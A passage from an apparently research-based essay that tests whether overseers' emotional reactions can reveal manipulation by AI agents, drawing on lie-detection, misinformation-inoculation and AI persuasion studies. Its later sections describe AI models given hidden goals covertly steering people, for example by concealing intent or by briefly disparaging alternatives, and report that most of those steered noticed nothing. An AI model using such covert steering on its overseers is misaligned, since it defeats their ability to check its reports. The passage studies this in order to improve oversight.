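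The other two experiments are more relevant to the rule. In the first, with 428 participants, the researchers trained people to attend to their own physiological signals, and these people then detected lies more accurately than a control group. The result was the same in the second, with 354 participants, which included a bogus form of training to check that thinking about oneself was not enough to improve accuracy. Because the researchers intervened, these experiments are better evidence that bodily signals can help than the heartbeat correlation is.

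A later study by Gunderson, ten Brinke and Sokol-Hessner is less encouraging. According to Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *Our unconscious instinct for lies* (2023), about 80 students first judged whether tones matched their heartbeat, then watched 32 videos of game show contestants and pleading relatives. Their blood vessels again narrowed more in response to lies, but their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, did not differ. The students judged about 55 percent of the videos correctly, while the researchers calculated that judgments based on the blood vessels would have been right about 68 percent of the time. For someone who leans toward neither "lie" nor "truth", these rates correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 2.1.

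However, students with good interoception were no better at detecting lies than the rest, even though their blood vessels showed a larger difference in response between lies and truths. If that is right, an overseer's body might respond differently to deception without the overseer being able to use that signal. The test of interoception may partly explain the result. Adams and colleagues studied 43 people who reliably felt their heartbeat at a particular delay. They estimated that between 54 and 98 percent of them felt it at a moment that matched neither of the two series of tones in the usual version of the test. Some of the students with poor scores may therefore have perceived their heartbeats well.

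The 68 percent figure also calls for caution. A difference between two averages can be real but too small to classify single cases reliably. If reactions to lies were on average a fifth of a standard deviation higher than reactions to truths, a large enough study would easily detect the difference, but the best cut-off would classify only about 54 percent of statements correctly. In 2015, Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg made this objection to earlier work by ten Brinke's group, and von Luxburg, Franz and Meyen (2024) published a technical comment on the blood vessel study.

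Two studies by other researchers used finger temperature, which should fall as blood vessels narrow. Van ’t Veer, Gallucci and colleagues (2015), in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, had their hypotheses and methods reviewed before collecting data. Their 155 participants watched people telling the truth or lying about their identity, first without knowing that lying was possible and then after a warning. After the warning, participants' fingers ended up 0.08°C warmer when the speaker was truthful than when the speaker lied, as predicted. Before the warning, they ended up 0.10°C colder when the speaker was truthful. The warning's effect on the difference between truthful and lying speakers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

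Participants rated liars as less trustworthy than truth-tellers, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. But the warning also lowered their trust in everyone by 0.35 points and did not significantly improve their direct judgments of who was lying, so it changed response bias more than discernment.

In *Your lies don't leave me cold*, Rahal, Siebers and colleagues (2024) measured the fingertip temperature of 95 participants as they watched people tell true or false stories about their social relationships. Temperature did not differ significantly between true and false stories, and if anything rose during the false ones. Participants liked and trusted the people they believed, including those who were lying.

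These failures do not directly contradict ten Brinke's results, because the speakers in both temperature studies had little to lose, and her own participants did not react to low-stakes lies either. But this explanation makes her finding less useful to overseers. If observers react to something in a frightened liar's face or voice, a written message from an AI agent contains nothing comparable. Even the behavioural signs of high-stakes lying are uncertain. FORRT's *Cry me a river*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a 2025 study reproduced only some of them. The phishing emails are closer to an overseer's situation, but the evidence there is only a correlation in older adults.

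### What is the feeling about?

People can't tell from a racing heart alone what caused it. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their current mood as information when making judgments, in effect asking themselves "How do I feel about it?" This works if the thing they are judging caused the mood, but misleads them otherwise. In their best-known experiment, Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported being less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Once they could attribute their mood to the rain, they apparently stopped using that mood to judge their lives.

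Later studies have found little support for the weather effect. Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined the answers of around a million Americans and found no reliable relationship between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine tests of whether mood influences such judgments and found small and inconsistent effects. These results are evidence against the idea that passing moods strongly affect how people judge their whole lives, a subject they know well. They are weaker evidence about how moods affect judgments of an unfamiliar message, because people have less other information to rely on.

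Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron (1974) studied a more intense feeling. A woman interviewed men who had just crossed either a high, swaying suspension bridge or a low, solid one, and offered them her telephone number. Of the men who took it, 9 out of 18 from the high bridge later called her, compared with 2 out of 16 from the low one. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction. The numbers are small, and the men chose their own bridges, so those on the high one may have been bolder already. Dutton and Aron therefore ran further tests, including one that compared men who had just crossed the high bridge with men who had had time to recover.

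A meta-analysis by Foster and colleagues (1998) found that arousal affected attraction even when people could easily tell where the arousal had come from, which complicates the explanation for the effect. Knowing the source of a feeling may therefore reduce its influence without removing it. The rigged game study by Kircanski and colleagues is consistent with this, since players could easily tell what had excited or angered them.

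When a reviewer is tired or already anxious, some of their alarm has causes other than the message, and it appears with honest and manipulative messages alike. Suppose that a rested reviewer feels alarmed when reading 60 percent of manipulative messages and 30 percent of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. After a bad night, they also feel alarmed at half of the messages that would otherwise have left them calm. They now feel alarmed at 80 percent of manipulative messages and 65 percent of honest ones, so the ratio falls to about 1.2 and each alarm is nearly worthless as evidence of manipulation.

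It would help reviewers to compare their reaction with how they felt just before opening the message. A change in feeling is better evidence than the feeling alone, because a bad night's sleep cannot explain why alarm began at the second sentence. But reviewers can only make this comparison if they noticed how they felt beforehand. They can also overcorrect, blaming lack of sleep for alarm that the message caused and so discarding a true signal.

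### Emotion and false news

Research on news headlines uses text and compares feelings with the truth more directly. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people about their emotions and then showed them true and false headlines. People who reported stronger emotions at the start, across a wide range of emotions, were more likely to believe the false headlines but not the true ones. Because the researchers measured emotion before showing any headlines, the finding is about people's existing emotional state, as with the tired reviewer, and cannot show whether false headlines produce a distinctive reaction.

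In four further experiments with 3,884 participants, Martel and colleagues encouraged some people to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. Relying on emotion increased belief in false headlines but not in true ones. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of this research, adds that it reduced discernment whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics. These experiments show that emotion is a poor guide when people follow it. They don't show whether emotion would be a good guide for overseers who follow the rule and treat a feeling as a reason for doubt, because participants were free to treat it as a reason to believe.

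The kind of emotion also matters. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, another review, reports that people in happier moods are generally more likely to believe false information and worse at telling when they are being deceived, while people in sadder moods are more skeptical. Anger makes people more likely to rely on superficial cues, and anxiety makes them more willing to consider views contrary to their own. So a reviewer in a good mood may be easier to deceive than a worried one, and less likely to suspect deception.

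Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, looked at people's reactions to the headlines themselves. People were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines provoked more emotion overall, although anger went with better discernment. In further studies, Bago and colleagues asked people to suppress their emotional reactions or reinterpret what provoked them, but neither instruction improved their discernment. Emotion may accompany poor judgment without causing it, for instance because emotional headlines are harder to judge. Or the instructions may have been too weak to change what people felt. In either case, an overseer who calms down has not thereby become a better judge of the message and still needs to check it.

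People may feel angry at false news because they have already recognised it as false, so the exception for anger may not support treating a feeling as evidence. Lühring and colleagues (2024) showed 422 people in Austria true and false news about COVID-19, and found more anger and less joy in response to the false items. Their analysis of what participants wrote about their reactions found that people in this educated and left-leaning sample were often angry because they had recognised a falsehood. Others can be angry because they believe the false claim and find it outrageous.

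Anger at being deceived comes from detecting the deception, so counting it as further evidence would count the same evidence twice. A reviewer who knows that the login server has been offline all week, and is annoyed to read that attackers are breaking into it, already has a better reason for doubt than the annoyance. If the reviewer feels annoyed before working out what is wrong, the feeling can still help them find where to look. Anger at the attackers, by contrast, may mean only that the reviewer believes the agent.

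Irritation or unease is therefore most worth an overseer's attention when it begins with a particular claim and the overseer knows enough about the subject to have noticed a mistake. General alarm is weaker evidence, and weaker still if the overseer was already anxious. Such feelings may be more useful to older adults who are good at sensing signals from their own bodies than to other people, but the evidence for that comes from a disputed test. These studies give no reason to expect pride or pleasure to be a useful warning, because people tended to like whoever they believed, and false news gave participants in the Austrian study less joy than true news.

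## Does teaching people to distrust emotional messages make them more accurate?

People who are poor at using their own reactions to judge a message might still learn to do it better. Nobody seems to have tried teaching overseers to treat alarm or pride as a warning, but psychologists have taught something similar to people who read news and social media. Their method, inoculation, teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. It is named after vaccination because people see a weak or silly example of the technique, along with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

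### The emotional-language video

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos about techniques common in misinformation. One of them, about a minute and a half long, deals with emotional language. It warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains how words that stir up fear or outrage can do this, and then shows humorous made-up examples. Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist who has tested the video, says in the Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a ‘prebunking’ technique* that its message is that people will call something disgusting if they want your attention, so you should be a bit sceptical when they do.

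This is close to the evidence version of the rule, but viewers learn to notice emotional wording rather than their own emotions. An overseer could apply the lesson without feeling anything. An overseer relying on it would also miss a calmly worded lie, even if the lie alarmed them.

To test the video, researchers usually show people invented social media posts, some in emotional language and some in neutral language, and ask how manipulative each one is. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this with 5,703 people in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. People who had watched the video were better at telling the two kinds of post apart, on average by about three tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.295). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen viewer would score higher than a randomly chosen non-viewer about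 58 percent of the time.

In the last of their experiments, with 2,220 people, the effect was still 0.230 after 29 days without a reminder. Some participants watched a second video on about the ninth day. At 29 days, the effect was 0.440 for those reminded how to spot emotional manipulation, but 0.258 for those reminded only that misinformation was a threat, which was hardly better than no reminder. So anyone training overseers would probably do better to repeat what to look for than to repeat how dangerous manipulation is.

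van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tried a 19-second video on Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. It used the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its example. Between a day and ten days later, a poll asked users to identify the technique in another invented headline, with two answers to choose from. About 60 percent of those who had seen the video chose emotional manipulation, compared with 38 percent of those who hadn't. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 percent.

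These are large differences, but only about 1 percent of the users who saw the poll answered it. The trained group had also watched at least half of an advertisement about manipulation, so they may already have been more interested in the subject. The more serious problem is that the poll's only headline was manipulative, so the poll measured the hit rate but not the false alarm rate. A user who had learned to answer "manipulation" to every headline would have got it right.

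### Recognising a technique and judging a claim

Maertens and colleagues avoided that problem by including neutral posts, but a neutral post is not the same as an honest emotional one. A person could get full marks on their test by judging only the wording of the posts, not whether they were true. Pennycook objects that emotional language doesn't make a claim false, since some things really are disgusting and legitimate news often says so.

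Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being fallacious. They reply that the same content can be presented without exploiting anyone's emotions, and that the training only makes people aware of attempts to manipulate their emotions, leaving them to judge the truth for themselves. This is a reasonable defence of the video as a lesson about rhetoric, but it doesn't establish whether people who watch it judge the truth any better.

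Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. They used headlines based on real examples of true and false news, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The video again helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it didn't make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. Stephan Lewandowsky and Beth Goldberg worked on both this paper and the original tests of the videos, so hostility to inoculation is unlikely to explain the result.

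In one of these studies, a participant could learn to distrust emotional wording and still judge headlines no better than chance. Each participant judged 32 headlines, 16 true and 16 false, and half of each kind had emotional wording. A participant who rejected every emotional headline and accepted the rest would reject 8 of the 16 false headlines and 8 of the 16 true ones. Their hit rate and false alarm rate would both be 50 percent, so their likelihood ratio would be 1. The same person would get everything right on a test where every manipulative post was emotional and every other post was neutral.

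A defender of inoculation could say that this design is unfair because it makes emotional wording useless as a clue. Outside the laboratory, misinformation does seem to contain more negative emotion than other content, and van der Linden and colleagues cite several studies that found this. If, for example, 60 percent of false stories and 40 percent of true ones used emotional wording, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 and the lesson would help a little. The objection is fair, but it means the value of the training depends on what people are reading, as Pennycook also points out. An overseer would need to know how often AI agents use emotional language when they are honest and when they are manipulating someone, which studies of news don't measure.

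Pennycook and colleagues found that the video improved discernment when they combined it with an accuracy prompt, a little extra footage reminding viewers to watch out for misinformation and to avoid believing things that aren't true. Neither the video nor the prompt worked alone. Pennycook's explanation is that people often don't think about whether a headline is true, so they need a reminder to apply what they have learned when judging one.

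The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, so the combined training reduced the rule's false alarms. That is surprising for a lesson in suspicion, but it would help overseers, who have to act on honest warnings. It is unclear whether overseers would need the prompt. They may already be thinking about accuracy because checking claims is their job, but someone approving the fortieth routine change of the day may not be.

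### How untrained readers treat emotional wording

The video may also have added little because people already distrust emotional wording. Earlier research on emotion and misinformation mostly compared different stories, so it couldn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the claim. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, took false claims from fact-checking organisations and wrote calm and emotional versions of each, keeping the central claim the same. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, emotional wording unexpectedly lowered belief among people who saw no fact-check, by 0.33 and 0.36 points on a five-point scale.

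Those experiments used only false claims, so they could not distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion. Phillips and colleagues' third analysis used data from the study with 32 headlines, looking only at the 509 people in its control group, who had received no training. Emotional wording lowered their belief in false headlines by 0.35 points on a six-point scale and in true headlines by 0.14 points. It therefore made them more suspicious of both, but also slightly better at telling true from false.

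This helps explain how both results can hold. Pennycook and colleagues' comparison group already marked down emotional headlines, and marked down the false ones more. The video may have taught viewers to name something they were already allowing for, since a person can distrust a shrill headline without being able to identify it as emotional manipulation. This explanation is untested, but a study could check whether the video helps the people who discount emotional wording least.

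Even without training, people's tendency to doubt emotional messages can make them less accurate when most messages are honest. In the control group, emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 on average and in true headlines by 0.14. If a share p of the headlines a person reads are false, the average gain is 0.35p and the average loss is 0.14(1 − p), so the gain is larger only if p is greater than 0.14/0.49, or about 29 percent. Phillips and colleagues warn that most people see far more true news than false, so emotional wording may make their judgments worse overall by leading them to doubt true claims. The same applies to an overseer whose AI agent is usually honest, unless believing a manipulative message does much more harm than doubting an honest one.

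The effect of emotional wording also varies a lot between claims. Across the 45 claims in the three experiments, it lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, with a standard deviation between claims of about 0.27. If the effects are normally distributed, emotional wording would increase belief in about one claim in five.

Before the second experiment, Phillips and colleagues measured how much negative emotion each version provoked, which helps test whether readers were responding to the wording or to their own feelings. The emotional version provoked significantly more than the calm one in five pairs, but not in the other five, despite its stronger language. If readers had been treating their feelings as a warning, they should have discounted the emotional version more in the first five pairs. According to the paper's results section, the discount was about two-thirds smaller in those pairs.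 The discussion section describes the opposite pattern, but the published coefficient agrees with the results section. If the results section is right, people distrust emotional language less when it moves them, which would count against a rule that relies on their emotional reactions. Ten pairs of claims are too few to settle the matter.

Phillips and colleagues also examined 58,358 Community Notes, which users of the social media platform X write to correct posts or add missing context. Other users rate how helpful each note is. As the share of negative language in a note rose from about 7 to 60 percent, the predicted chance that a user would rate it helpful fell from 63 to 49 percent. These notes are warnings, so they resemble an AI agent's report to a reviewer more closely than headlines do. An honest agent that writes in alarming language may lose some credibility, although the emotional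 notes may simply have been worse.

By contrast, the posts that these notes were correcting received more likes and shares when their language was more emotional. Like the players of the rigged game, people may respond to a message in ways that don't match what they believe about it.

### When nobody asks about manipulation

In most of these experiments, researchers asked participants to judge each message. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would use the lesson without being asked. They built a scrolling feed that looked like a social media site and told participants to behave as they normally would. Partway down, the feed stopped and played either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. The researchers then recorded how long people looked at each post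 and whether they liked or shared it.

Wang and colleagues did this four times, with 3,832 people in total. In two of the experiments, the feed contained real tweets, and the video had essentially no effect on how people treated the emotional ones. In the third, the feed contained invented posts from the original tests of the videos, covering five manipulation techniques, and the video didn't reduce sharing of the emotional posts. In the fourth, the feed contained only the posts designed to test emotional language. This was the only experiment in which people who had watched the video shared fewer of the manipulative posts, and the effect was small (d = 0.16). The video had no clear effect on likes or viewing time in any of the experiments.

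Wang and colleagues connect this to the transfer problem in psychology, the difficulty of applying something learned in one setting to another. The viewers had finished the video moments earlier, yet a few other kinds of post were enough to make the effect disappear. However, the experiments measured behaviour, not belief, so viewers may have doubted posts they shared anyway.

An overseer's work falls somewhere between this feed and a test with direct questions about manipulation. Overseers judge messages as part of the job, which should make it easier to remember the training. But the messages will cover many topics, most will be routine, and nothing will mark the ones that call for the training.

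### Better judgment or more suspicion?

When training does change people's answers, it may have improved their discernment or only shifted their response bias. Suppose overseers read 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones and flag those they think are manipulative. The table compares two training courses, using invented figures.

| | Manipulative messages flagged (hits) | Honest messages flagged (false alarms) | Likelihood ratio | d′ | Correct judgments out of 200 |
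|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 130 |
| After a course that only adds suspicion | 75 | 46 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 129 |
| After a course that improves discernment | 75 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 145 |

Both courses raise the hit rate from 60 to 75 percent. The first only makes people quicker to call a message manipulative, so the 15 extra hits come with 16 extra false alarms, and d′, which measures how well people distinguish manipulative messages from others, does not change. No one could have used the Instagram poll to distinguish the two courses.

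In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued that inoculation research had produced results like those of the first course. They reanalysed data from five earlier papers on two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation and uses six techniques, including emotional language, to win followers. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation that covers three techniques, including fearmongering. Emotional language is only part of what the games teach, so they test the rule less directly than the video does.

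Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment by how reliably people's ratings separated true items from false ones, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The score can be read as the chance that a person will rate a random true item above a random false one. They measured response bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean people were readier to call any item false.

In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, discernment rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and bias towards suspicion rose from −0.09 to 0.04. In standardised terms, the change in bias was more than twice as large (0.40 compared with 0.17). In a smaller study of 96 *Bad News* players, bias clearly rose, from 0.07 to 0.24, while discernment barely changed (0.73 to 0.75). In a study of *Go Viral!*, players' discernment rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, so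 much of the gain may have come from taking the test more than once. Players' bias rose from 0.05 to 0.21, while the control group's hardly changed.

The paper's title is a little too strong, since some of these gains in discernment are statistically significant. But the gains are small, the largest dataset uses only five news items, and the increase in suspicion is clearer.

Researchers who favour inoculation answered with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants in total. It found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting in general. This resembles the second course in the table.

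In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford reviews the dispute and says the meta-analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them doesn't remove it, and they shouldn't count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary study. He cites an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, which found that inoculation made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

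Another independent test was also discouraging. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, gave 6,816 people one of six short inoculations or none, then showed them 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. They found almost no evidence that any inoculation protected people's beliefs or their ability to tell true climate claims from false ones. But the inoculations used approaches such as explaining the scientific consensus or encouraging positive feelings about climate action, and none taught people to recognise emotional language, so the result casts more doubt on inoculation in general than on the video.

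The meta-analysis is the better evidence on whether training makes people distrust everything, because it covers far more experiments and includes videos. It is less convincing on whether people become better judges of the truth. Pennycook and colleagues note that earlier research mostly used invented material that made no true or false claims. If the unreliable items in an experiment contain the technique and the reliable ones don't, people can improve their discernment score just by recognising the technique. The improvement disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues separated wording from truth. Both sides may therefore have correct results from tests that measure different skills.

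Overseers need the harder skill of telling manipulative messages from honest ones whatever their tone, because an agent can report a real attack in alarming language or ask for something dangerous calmly. A fair test of overseer training would include many messages of both kinds, because someone who had learned only to distrust alarming language would misjudge all of them.

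## Do people feel anything when an AI system manipulates them?

So far, the evidence on whether manipulation produces a noticeable feeling has involved fraudsters, liars and headlines. Experiments in which AI systems try to influence people are closer to the overseer's situation, but in hardly any did researchers ask people what they felt at the time. They measured how often the systems used emotional pressure, whether it worked, and whether people noticed anything.

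### Does the pressure do the work?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the matter with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as turning the person against the policy. In one version the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group instead read cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

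The eight cues came from the catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues and included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging other people, and making the person doubt their surroundings or their own perception. In the policy conversations, a second language model judged that at least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the first model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal.

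The extra manipulation had surprisingly little effect. On public policy, both versions of the model generally influenced people more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, Akbulut and colleagues report that the version with manipulative instructions had a clear advantage in only two cases. That version strengthened more people's existing views about the investments and reversed more people's choice of supplement.

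The 8.8 percent figure also gives a rough idea of how often an overseer would have any pressure to notice. If cues were scattered at random, the chance that five replies would include at least one cue would be 1 − 0.912⁵, or about 37 percent. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figure lower. So most short conversations with a model that was covertly steering people would have contained none of the eight cues. We can't get a false alarm rate from the experiment, because the comparison group read cards and nobody counted how often the same model appeals to fear when it has no hidden goal.

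Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position if the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. If fear and guilt do put people off, the rule would mostly warn overseers about attempts that would fail anyway. Or people may have felt the pressure and resisted because of it, in which case they were already following something like the rule without training. The researchers didn't ask participants why they resisted.

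These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers compared each cue with four outcomes and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Testing all eight cues would give 32 correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance, although the actual number was smaller because the analysis left out the rarest cues. The model also chose its cues during the conversation, so it may have used guilt when a person was already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it. The comparison between the two versions of the model doesn't have this last weakness, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

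A smaller experiment also found little benefit from adding psychological tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Participants discussed the problems with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim of steering them towards harm, or an agent with a similar hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

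In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases when the agent had only a hidden aim, 59.6 percent when it also used the tactics, and 28.3 percent when it was neutral. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 percent for the hidden aim alone and 35.8 percent for the neutral agent.) In the emotional problems, the corresponding figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 percent. People's ratings of the options showed a slightly different pattern, since the tactics seemed to help with financial problems and hinder with emotional ones. Overall, the tactics had no clear advantage over the hidden aim alone.

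This is poor evidence about alarm, because the agent rarely tried to cause it. When it could choose its tactics, it mostly tried to make people feel good. "Pleasure induction," as Sabour and colleagues call it, appeared in 45.8 percent of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8 percent of those about financial ones. Guilt appeared in 5.1 and 2.4 percent, and urgency in 0.3 and 3.0 percent. The experiment therefore can't settle whether urgency works, but an overseer who relied on feeling hurried to notice manipulation would have had very little warning.

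### Persuasion by weight of facts

Much of the influence seems to come from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Each model received one of eight strategies at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that were more personal did worse than this basic instruction. They were moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a campaigning technique that draws out people's own experiences.

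The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that had gone through their developers' own final training.

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, giving people many true and relevant facts is rational persuasion, which is no threat to an overseer. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That is nine or ten false claims per conversation. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. A reviewer who received 25 findings about the login code, nine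 of them wrong, would probably feel that the agent had been thorough.

In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The advantage depended on how much the AI wrote. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

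Participants in these experiments also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". This is the closest the research comes to directly testing whether a feeling is evidence of manipulation, although the feeling was suspicion, not alarm. The ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. People were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

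A reviewer who knows the code would surely catch more errors than a member of the public discussing policy with a stranger. The researchers told every AI system in the opinion experiments to argue with information, so the results show that AI can persuade people without using fear, but not that facts persuade better than fear. The human persuaders provide a partial comparison. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

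Factual appeals can stir feelings too. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, raised about 15 pence more per person. People also rated it higher than the fundraisers for emotional impact and for every other technique on the questionnaire. The researchers suspect that these ratings partly reflected a general sense of having been convinced. If the emotion was real, it came from reasons people could examine, and an overseer following the rule would count it as a false alarm whenever those reasons were true.

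### Who notices?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4 percent of them chose one, which is close to chance. Others asked one of five AI models for recommendations. When the model listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent chose one. When the model was instructed to persuade, 61.2 percent chose one.

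Only 22.3 percent of the people in that last group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Detection accuracy, the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were, was 17.9 percent, counting zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. When the model was also instructed to hide its intent, it persuaded 40.7 percent of people, 14.6 percent noticed bias, and detection accuracy fell to 9.5 percent. Most people did not notice the persuasion, but most of those who did could identify the promoted books.

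Participants had plenty of emotional language to notice. In the group where the model was told to persuade but not to hide it, superlatives and emotional wording appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Participants may have taken this for the normal enthusiasm of a bookseller.

The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were quieter, such as attaching caveats and warnings to the other books or describing them flatly and briefly. Salvi and colleagues caution that these are associations, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each person. Emotional wording was also so nearly universal that the analysis could hardly have detected its effect. But the quieter tactics are a serious problem for a rule based on feelings. Suppose the agent in the login case offers three fixes and gives two of them a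 dull sentence and a vague warning. The agent has steered the reviewer towards the third, but its message is unlikely to provoke an emotional reaction.

People also didn't feel much indignation when they learned which books were sponsored. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and could change their minds after the researchers revealed the sponsorships. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book started between 30 and 39 percent and fell by about 5 percentage points.

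Both this experiment and the one by Sabour and colleagues included a comparison group, so we can roughly estimate how well people's suspicion indicated manipulation. Salvi and colleagues' comparison figure below is an estimate based on the chat that only listed sponsored books first. Detection accuracy there was 3.6 percent overall and 37.6 percent among people who reported bias, which implies that about 9.6 percent reported it. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives, so their figures count people who mentioned them unprompted.

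| Experiment | What the system was trying to do | Suspicious when steered | Suspicious in comparison group | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Persuade | 22.3% | about 9.6% | 2.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Persuade and hide it | 14.6% | about 9.6% | 1.5 |
| Sabour and colleagues, financial | Steer towards harm | 13.2% | 0% | cannot be calculated |
| Sabour and colleagues, financial | Same, with tactics | 28.9% | 0% | cannot be calculated |
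| Sabour and colleagues, emotional | Steer towards harm | 8.1% | 2.5% | 3.2 |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional | Same, with tactics | 9.7% | 2.5% | 3.9 |

The ratios are uncertain because Sabour and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group, so 2.5 percent is one person, and the comparison chat in the book experiment also slightly favoured sponsored books. The low hit rates are more reliable, since they appear in both experiments. People who became suspicious often had good reason, but at least seven in ten of the people being steered by a system gave no sign of suspicion. In the book experiment, 77.7 percent of people facing open persuasion noticed nothing, compared with about 90.4 percent in the comparison chat. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.86 for noticing nothing, so an overseer who feels no suspicion should be only slightly reassured.

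In the financial problems, adding psychological tactics raised the share of suspicious people from 13.2 to 28.9 percent without making the agent more harmful. This hints in the rule's favour, since the tactics may mainly have made the agent easier to detect, but the difference is about six people and could be chance. In the book experiment, hidden persuasion was less effective than open persuasion, raising sponsored choices by 18.3 percentage points over the search page, compared with 38.8. Watchful overseers who forced AI systems to be subtle might therefore weaken the manipulation they failed to notice, although nobody has tested this.

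### Noticing, and replying anyway

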